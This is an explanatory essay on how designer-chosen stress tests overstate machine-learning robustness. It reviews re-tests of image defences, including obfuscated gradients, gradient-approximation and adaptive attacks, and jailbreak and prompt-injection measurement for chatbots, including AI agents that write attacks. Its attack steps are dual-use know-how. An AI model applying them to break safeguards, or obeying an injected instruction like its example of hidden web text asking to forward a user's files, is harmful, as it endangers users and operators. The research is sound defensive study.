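# Who picks the perturbations: why stress tests chosen by a system's designers overstate its robustness

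## How robustness is tested, and why the choice of test matters

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when its inputs or surroundings change. Engineers measure it by deliberately making such changes and counting how often the system still works. They might add noise to photographs before a classifier labels them, or reword a forbidden request before sending it to a chatbot. Interest in these tests grew in the 2010s, after researchers found that image classifiers with excellent scores on ordinary photographs would mislabel the same photographs when someone changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

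The score from a robustness test depends as much on which changes the tester tried as on the system itself, though readers tend to take it as a fact about the system alone. The tester is usually the designer, meaning whoever built the system or defence under test, whether a company or a research team. Outsiders who pick their own changes often get a far worse score from the same system.

### The terms, in three examples

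A perturbation is a change to a system's input or surroundings, made to see whether the system still behaves as intended. For a classifier that reads road signs from photographs, it could be a slight brightening of some pixels. The perturbation set is all the changes a test allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) called this set S in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For images, they let an attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the classifier still gets right when an attacker can choose any change in the set for each input. If the attacker can make the classifier misread 600 of 1,000 photographs, its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

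In tests of a program that plays Go, the opponent varies, and the perturbation set might be every way of playing that the rules permit. A designer who tests the program against a fixed collection of older programs is using static attacks, which do not change in response to the system under test. An opponent trained specifically to beat this program is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. A held-out attack is one the designer neither saw nor used while building the defence, such as a style of play missing from the program's training.

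In chatbot testing, red-teaming is any deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for weapon instructions wrapped in a story. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". A prompt injection comes from a source other than the user, such as a web page the chatbot reads that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger. Testers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. A third-party evaluator is a tester from outside the organisation that built the chatbot.

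All three examples need a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the road signs, the threat model might be that the attacker wants to cause any misreading, knows the classifier's inner workings, and can shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

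### Why a test gives an upper bound

Let P(s) be the system's performance under perturbation s, for instance the share of signs it reads correctly. Worst-case robustness is the lowest performance anywhere in the perturbation set:

R(S) = the minimum of P(s) over all s in S.

A tester tries only some of these changes, a subset T of S. Because every change in T is also in S, the minimum over S can't be higher than the minimum over T. So R(T) ≥ R(S), with equality only if T contains a change as damaging as the worst in S. If a classifier scores 80% under blur, 70% under noise and 20% under rotation, a designer who tests only blur and noise reports 70%. Adding more tests can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged.

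Robust accuracy applies the same reasoning to each input separately, since the attacker may choose a different change for each photograph before the tester averages the results. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, one minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks.

Every empirical result is therefore an upper bound on robustness. A successful attack proves that the system can fail. Goodfellow (2018) observes in *New CleverHans Feature* that when an attack fails, nobody learns whether a different attack would have worked. The bound holds only if the attacks stay inside the stated threat model and the successes are real. A tester who counts harmless answers as harmful can make a system look weaker than it is. Testing on a sample of photographs also adds sampling error, in either direction.

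Establishing a lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that none of the changes in S causes an error. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues prefer them where they are available, but note that they cover only the specific examples checked. They also note that, as of 2019, the best unproven defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything provable.

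### A defence with five holes

The possible gap between the bound and the truth depends on how the tester picks T. Suppose exactly 100 types of attack exist, and a defence blocks 95 of them completely, while the other five always work.

The designer built the defence with ten particular types in mind and tests it on those ten. The attack success rate is 0%. A more scrupulous tester draws ten types at random from the full hundred. The chance that all five weaknesses fall among the 90 types left out is

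(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

So the scrupulous tester also reports 0% more often than not. This tester would have to try 45 types to have a 95% chance of finding even one weakness. A tester who runs all 100 and averages the results gets 5%, which is an accurate average but a poor forecast of how often a determined attacker will succeed. An attacker who can try all 100 always succeeds, and needs about 17 tries on average when trying them in random order.

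Nobody knows how many real attacks there are or how much they overlap. A real tester is therefore worse off than the one in the example, who had a full set of a hundred to draw from.

### Four ways the result comes out too high

Four choices by the designer can inflate a result, and each needs a different remedy. The designer may leave changes that matter out of S, search S weakly, test with changes that also shaped the training, or report an average where the worst case matters.

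In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected mainly to what S leaves out. Much of the work they reviewed tested tiny pixel changes and gave security as the reason. A common example was a subtly altered stop sign that would fool a self-driving car, but they pointed out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. People who pirate pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Hardly anyone would notice an image shifted sideways by one pixel, yet the shift usually counts as a large change under the standard pixel-by-pixel measures and so falls outside S. A designer can therefore report the correct worst case for such a set and still know little about the system in use. Carlini and colleagues defend the narrow sets by arguing that a classifier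 that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, so the test can expose a bad defence even though it cannot certify a good one.

Weak search is a different fault, because here S may be sensible. Even for one small photograph, S contains far too many variants to try them all, so testers use an algorithm to look for damaging ones. Most such algorithms follow the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes increase the classifier's error fastest. A defence can make that direction useless to the search without removing the errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this problem. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues called the gap between the true risk and the risk a particular attack uncovers "obscurity". They measured it with a search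 that needs no gradient because it changes the image in random directions and records how the output changes. With the same pixel changes permitted, accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for one defence, PixelDefend, and from 75% to 0% for another, the High-level Guided Denoiser. The training method of Mądry and colleagues did not collapse in this way, though Uesato and colleagues could say only that its accuracy was below the original 47%.

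Overlap between test and training is harder to detect from outside. Carlini and colleagues warn designers against testing only with the attacks they trained on, since a defence can fit the quirks of one attack. Young (2025) looked for signs of such overlap in ten publicly available safety filters, programs that screen requests before a chatbot sees them, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. The new set had only 145 prompts. Many of its attacks posed as business or research requests, so some of the gap may exist because the new prompts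 were harder.

Overlap appears to explain only part of the progress in this area. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness against jailbreaks, includes an experiment in which older models received extra training to simulate exposure to a public benchmark. Attack success fell by 27.9% on average on the benchmark and by 26.1% on a fresh set of harmful goals, so the benefit carried over. The retrained models still did much worse than the latest ones, which suggests that leaked test material was not the main cause of recent gains. However, the fresh set contained new goals, not new attack methods. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an attempt at a shared standard, warns that developers may train a system to recognise the form of a jailbreak and reject it even when the request inside is harmless. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends using both held-out attacks,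 which can reveal how far a defence generalises, and adaptive attacks, which reveal whether it has merely moved the weak spot.

Averages can overstate robustness even when the tests are otherwise sound. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing the failure, yet an adversary may be able to find it directly. Goodfellow describes an extreme case with n photographs and n attacks, where each attack fools the classifier on only one photograph, a different one each time. Reported separately, every attack has a success rate of 1/n, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each photograph succeeds on all of them.

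A chatbot can be less robust than a test suggests simply because an attacker can repeat a request. Researchers usually report the success rate for one attempt per request, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, in their original wording, with no jailbreak. In the main benchmark, none of their three graders had counted any of Llama 2's answers to these requests as a success. When the model generated 100 answers to each request, one of the graders, itself a language model, counted a success on half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent,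 and picking the best of 100 gives the grader 100 chances to make a mistake, so the true figure may be lower.

None of the four requires bad faith. Designers are likely to test against the same attacks they thought of while building the system. Carlini and colleagues add that it is easy to believe in a defence after months of work on it, and that an attack that fails because of a bug in the test code looks exactly like one that fails because the defence is good. They advise designers to then switch sides and try as hard as they can to break their own work.

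### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers have long tested systems on the assumption that the attacker knows everything except the key. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even then. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Designs leak, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a whole system.

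Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They treat a defence's method as public but let the defence keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided that the designer can replace it easily and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Because attackers are assumed to know the method, tests should use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific defence. Gilmer and colleagues add that if the attacker has to commit to a method before the designer builds the defence, the designer can collect examples of the attack and train against them. A static test gives the designer that advantage, but real attackers seldom will. When outsiders later re-tested twelve language model defences with adaptive attacks, they broke defences whose designers had reported almost no successful attacks.

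The assumption can be too harsh. Goodfellow concedes that some attackers get no second try, because they are short of time or because the service bans accounts that probe it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that success rates ignore the attacker's costs. If a test allows ten attempts, a model that fails on the first and a model that fails on the tenth both score 100%, though the second costs the attacker ten times as much. They want designers to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* takes the opposite view of small differences, arguing that a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to break instead of one.

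When attackers have limited budgets, the amount of computing an attack needs is a better guide to robustness than its success rate alone, but the result still depends on which attacks the designer chooses to test. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computing needed to reach a 50% success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model. A gradient-based attack took about 400 trillion arithmetic operations, while a set of ready-made templates took about 23 trillion. The attacker will use the templates, because breaking a system takes only as much computing as the least demanding attack that works. A designer who measures only the more demanding attacks therefore still overstates robustness.

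### Why language models leave more to the tester

Tests on images have a conventional S, even if it has faults. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have no counterpart. An altered photograph of a cat should still look like a cat, which limits what the attacker may do. A chatbot should never give bomb-making instructions, whatever text it receives, so any text is a possible attack. Some attacks plainly should not count, such as giving the model a harmful passage and asking it to repeat it, but there is no agreed rule for excluding them.

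Researchers also lack an agreed definition of success. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgment, unlike checking whether a classifier's label is correct, and researchers now commonly use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues describe a problem that can arise when the defence contains a filter similar to the judge. The filter removes the answers the judge would have marked as harmful and lets through harmful answers that the judge also misses, so the defence gets a near-perfect score.

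The grading method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and graded the answers in several ways. The attack worked in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model scored the answers for how specific and convincing they were. The researchers also read the 50 final answers from one of the three models themselves and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

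Rando and colleagues consider objections to their own argument. Researchers may have dropped bounded problems because real attackers face no such bounds, which would be an improvement. Preventing jailbreaks may even be simpler than classifying images, since some outputs should not appear in any context. But they note that a user can split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but attribute this to progress on average-case failures and see barely any improvement in the worst case.

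## Defences against adversarial images, broken by attacks designed for them

Image classifiers have the longest record of outsiders re-testing published defences. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams with overlapping members re-tested 32 defences and at least partly broke 30 of them. Most of the designers had tested honestly, and some extensively, but they had used attacks that their own defence happened to stop.

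### How an attack on an image works

Adversarial images are photographs altered to fool a classifier, like those in Section 1. Most of the tests below use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and aeroplanes. Some use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so to a classifier it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here between 0 and 1. Write d for the list of changes an attacker makes to those numbers. Two limits on d are common:

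- L-infinity: the largest single change in d is at most ε.
- L2: the square root of the sum of all the squared changes is at most ε.

For CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values in an image by that amount, the change has an L2 length of about 1.74. Turning a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 length of only 1, but that change is more than thirty times the L-infinity limit. A defence can therefore do well under one limit and badly under the other.

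The standard search for damaging changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L(x, y), a number that rises as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label y for image x. Under an L-infinity limit, the search runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 values the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
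3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, anywhere from ten to several thousand times.

In symbols, each round computes

x_next = clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))).

Take a colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. The search might start at 103. If a brighter pixel raises the loss, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which step 4 pulls back to 108. (Despite the name, the search climbs the loss.)

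Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence. In each round of training, the designer runs PGD against the current classifier and then trains it to label the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

minimise over w: the average of [the maximum over d in S of L(x + d, y; w)],

where w stands for the classifier's internal settings and S for the perturbation set. PGD handles the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. On CIFAR-10, under the usual limit, this gave a robust accuracy of about 47%. Many later designers reported more than that.

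### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detectors. They first attacked as if they didn't know a detector was there, but with a stronger algorithm than most of the designers had used, and six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected. They then designed an attack for each detector, and all ten detectors failed.

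One of the ten defences gave the classifier an extra class reserved for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier with its extra class included, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Attacks they designed against a copy of the classifier, trained on different images, also fooled the original 98% of the time.

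Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits that came from how the MNIST images were prepared. Each digit is centred in a larger frame, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. Standard attacks made some of these pixels slightly nonzero, which the detector picked up. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame.

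The best of the ten defences switched off parts of the network at random, ran each image through it repeatedly, and rejected images whose label kept changing. The first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A designer could reasonably have stopped there and reported the result as an adaptive test. Carlini and Wagner worked out that their loss function was poorly suited to the search, replaced it, and reached 98% success. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times larger than on an undefended network, though people still could not see them. They called this the only defence of the ten they had not completely broken.

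Seven of the ten designers had not released their code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors, which leaves some doubt about individual figures. There is much less doubt in the two later re-tests, where more of the designers had shared code.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

The next re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye and the same two researchers, covered nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design stopped the gradient from pointing towards damaging changes, even though such changes still existed. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

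Rounding is the simplest way to obfuscate a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier. One pixel has the value 0.52, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.05. The classifier gives the right label when the rounded value u is below 0.55, so a suitable loss is u − 0.55, which is positive when the label is wrong. At the start u is 0.5, so the label is right.

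PGD finds the gradient by working backwards through the calculation and multiplying the slopes of its steps. The loss rises by 1 for each unit of u, so that step has a slope of 1. The rounding step has a slope of 0, because u stays at 0.5 when the pixel goes from 0.52 to 0.521. The product is 1 × 0 = 0, so PGD does not change the pixel. After ten thousand rounds the picture is still the same, and the designer records a successful defence.

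The attacker can keep the real rounding step when running the classifier and replace it with a smooth function of about the same shape only when computing the gradient. Rounding hardly changes a value, so the natural substitute is the function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1. The product of the slopes is now 1 × 1 = 1, and the search moves upwards. With steps of 0.02, the pixel goes to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, and then to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The label is now wrong, and the pixel has moved by 0.04, which is within the limit.

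Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so the search often needs more steps, but it still finds an adversarial image. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes worked much less well against one defence and not at all against another.

They used the method on thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and has zero slope everywhere else. The designers knew this would defeat ordinary PGD, so they wrote their own attack for the encoded images, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. The new attack replaced each jump with a ramp and reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported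 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined classifier had been trained against the designers' weak attack, and that training did not protect it from a stronger one.

Random steps obfuscate gradients too, because a gradient the attacker computes for one random draw may be useless for the next. One defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded its edges. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". The researchers who re-tested it averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%.

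The paper lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one that uses it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient search missed.
- A larger limit does not lead to more successes.

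The designers of thermometer encoding had one of these signs in their own results. Images made to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack left it at 80%. Other researchers soon began to use the list of signs as a test for defences to pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence without any of them may still have obfuscated gradients.

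### Thirteen defences that had mostly passed adaptive tests

Designers responded to these findings by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one. They picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general, though they settled on the list before they knew the outcomes. All but one of the design teams replied when contacted, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

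Designers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. One detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. Its designers sensibly borrowed a 2018 method, PGD averaged over the noise, and reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, and that the detector was picking up this confidence. So they instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images, though it rejects some ordinary images by mistake.

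Another defence combined several classifiers through an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by half the full range, which can't be right. An attacker allowed that much change can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. The error arose because the software took an exponential and then a logarithm. These cancel out mathematically, but with a computer's limited precision they ruined the gradient. An attack that removed these steps and ran repeatedly from different starting points cut accuracy at the usual limit on pixel changes from 57% to under 5%.

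A third defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make gradients useless. In each layer of the network it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can alter which outputs are kept. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. The designers had run PGD for at most 40 steps, and increasing this to 400 did not reliably strengthen the attack. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

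Testing a defence with many attacks does not guard against overstating its robustness if the attacks all work alike. The designers of one defence ran three attacks closely related to PGD, for ten steps each, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that if one of these attacks fails, the others probably will too. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks all used known techniques, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

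The table gives robust accuracy for some of the defences in the last two re-tests. The rows use different images and limits, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | Images | Designers' figure | Re-tested | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner |
| PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner |
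| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image (best version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 47% | not lowered | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner |

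### A standard set of attacks

One way to keep designers from running weak attacks on their own defences is to fix the attacks in advance. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the designer to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradient, so a rounding step alone does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce, Hein and others also set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defences under the same limits.

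AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks gives lower scores than a short run of PGD, and it can change the ranking of defences. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, trained the same small network in several ways. Under ten steps of PGD, the network kept 51.8% accuracy with plain adversarial training and 53.6% with a refinement called MART. Under AutoAttack, it kept 46.7% with either method.

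Reported progress also slowed considerably. Wang and colleagues put it at about one percentage point a year since 2018, excluding methods that add training data. They collected results for 18 published methods, some from RobustBench, and the best had a robust accuracy of 53.65% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Their own method reached 58.61%, a gain equal to about five years of progress at that rate.

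### A defence that a fixed set of attacks misses

Their method, DUCAT, pairs each real class with a dummy class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has twenty outputs instead of ten. In training, the designer steers ordinary photographs of cats mostly towards "cat" and adversarial ones towards "dummy cat". In use, the system converts any dummy answer to the real class it is paired with, so both outputs count as "cat".

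Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why AutoAttack overrates this design. AutoAttack's attacks try to push the score of some other output above that of the correct one. Suppose a photograph of a cat starts with scores of 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. The easiest way to displace "cat" is to raise "dummy cat", and the training has made that easier still. The attack might finish with cat at 3, dummy cat at 6 and dog at 4. This meets the attack's objective, but the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so its final answer is still correct.

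A real success requires some third output to beat both members of the pair. If z_y is the score of the correct class and z_y′ that of its dummy, the attacker needs

max(z_y, z_y′) < the highest score among all the other outputs.

DAWA pushes both scores down at once and puts more weight on whichever is higher. With 100 steps, it cut DUCAT's accuracy from 58.61% to 32.01%. A version with 1,000 steps and specific wrong classes as targets cut it to 29.52%. Within three steps, DAWA had lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did in 4,900. Yu and colleagues also attacked two other versions of the defence on CIFAR-10 and all three on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points each time.

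Plain adversarial training on the same network scores 46.74% under AutoAttack, so the dummy classes seem to have made the classifier about 17 points less robust. The two scores come from different papers and different attacks, but the drop fits the pattern of thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All, where an addition to adversarial training raised the reported score and lowered the real one.

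Wang and colleagues considered attackers who know about the dummy classes. They aimed ten-step PGD at randomly chosen outputs, both real and dummy, and found it weaker than the ordinary version, as expected, since a random target is usually harder to reach than the nearest wrong class. In their threat model, the attacker knows the network but not which dummy belongs to which class, because the translation from dummy to real class happens outside the network and a designer could shuffle the pairs. Under the rule from Section 1, a defence may keep a secret only if attackers cannot work it out by querying the system, and this secret does not qualify. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could infer the pairs from repeated queries, and anyone who holds the network could run an ordinary attack on a few cat photographs and see which dummy class the network outputs.

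AutoAttack is still useful. It exposed the weakness of an earlier version of this defence, in which Wang and colleagues had completely separated ordinary and adversarial images. That version had very high accuracy under the PGD attack used in its training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. However, AutoAttack's four attacks have been public since 2020, and they are static attacks for every later defence.

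### AI agents as attackers

An attacker that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it would avoid this weakness. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this. It includes 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises with clean, simple code. The agent was given the code and 1,000 images, which it had to alter within a fixed limit. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

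The best agent on the published defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. It broke 13 of the 24 exercises, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages to see where the agent got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and completed a full PGD attack on 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps but never found the fix. It also broke none of the 16 defences that used an outdated version of the TensorFlow programming library.

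Some of the 51 defences already had published attacks, which might have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving the agent the earlier attack paper did not noticeably improve its results. The cost per defence was between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

These results date from March 2025 and are weak evidence of what agents can do now. A year later, the agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues may still be right that no fixed procedure can replace an adaptive attack, but an agent that studies each defence separately is not a fixed procedure. A designer could run one for a few dollars before publishing.

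### What has held up

Adversarial training has held up best against these attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not lower the figure that Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and they noted that the designers had already checked for all five warning signs. The only other defence of the nine that held up was a variant of adversarial training, which claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual limit. Later attacks have slightly lowered the original 47% (see Section 1), but by much less than the falls in the table.

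One likely reason is that the designer has to run a strong attack throughout training, so the classifier is trained on the weak spots that PGD can find. The method also leaves the gradient usable, so an attack on the finished classifier is a fair test. Both advantages disappear if the attack used in training is weak, as happened with thermometer encoding.

The protection covers only the perturbations chosen for training. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier in this way at the usual limit of 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at several limits. It kept 63.9% accuracy at 4/255 and 46.7% at 8/255, but only 13.7% at 16/255 and 0.4% at 32/255. Training against L-infinity changes also gives only limited protection under other measures of distance, and no pixel limit describes changes such as rotation or fog. Wang and colleagues also report that classifiers trained with advanced versions of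 the method still typically lose more than ten points of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

Commercial systems that read images remain easy to fool. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD, an existing algorithm, against publicly available image models. They then showed the altered images to commercial assistants whose inner workings they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get six such systems to misidentify a person or accept a forbidden image, and between 22% and 100% succeeded, depending on the system and the task. They regard these results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

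## Image benchmarks whose corruptions resemble the training data

Many of the changes that cause image classifiers to make mistakes, such as fog, camera shake and saving a file at low quality, don't involve an attacker. Researchers call these changes corruptions. Tests of corruptions usually report average performance because nobody is searching for the worst case. That average can overstate a classifier's robustness if the corrupted test images resemble its training images.

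### A list of fifteen corruptions

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which look like different kinds of grain.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
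- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions in all. Some types are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

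Suppose a classifier mislabels 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of pictures at five increasing levels of fog, and AlexNet mislabels 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The classifier's corruption error for fog is the ratio of the two sums, 250/400, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all 15 types of corruption. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

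Much of that improvement comes from ResNet-50 being better at classifying clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much corruption raised each network's error above its error on clean images. ResNet-50's increase was 105% of AlexNet's, so by this measure it was slightly less robust.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations", which introduced ImageNet-C, asks designers not to train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions and warns that doing so would lead them to overestimate a model's robustness. It allows training on other distortions.

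### Training pictures that look like the test

Designers often improve a classifier by augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training photographs to the training data. Several new augmentation methods greatly improved results on ImageNet-C, and their designers took care to leave out the benchmark's 15 corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed why leaving the test corruptions out of training may not be enough. They trained small networks with several augmentations, none of them motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred pictures. Networks trained on shifted or rotated copies did much better than a network trained without augmentation, while colour changes brought no gain. The training method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and a stack of slightly shifted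 copies looks like a blurred picture.

To measure such resemblances, they took a network that had learned without any of these augmentations. Its last hidden layer turns each picture into a list of numbers. For any alteration t, they recorded how far that list moves on average over 100 photographs, and called the result f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

the minimum, over 100,000 sampled augmentations a, of ‖f(a) − the average f(c)‖,

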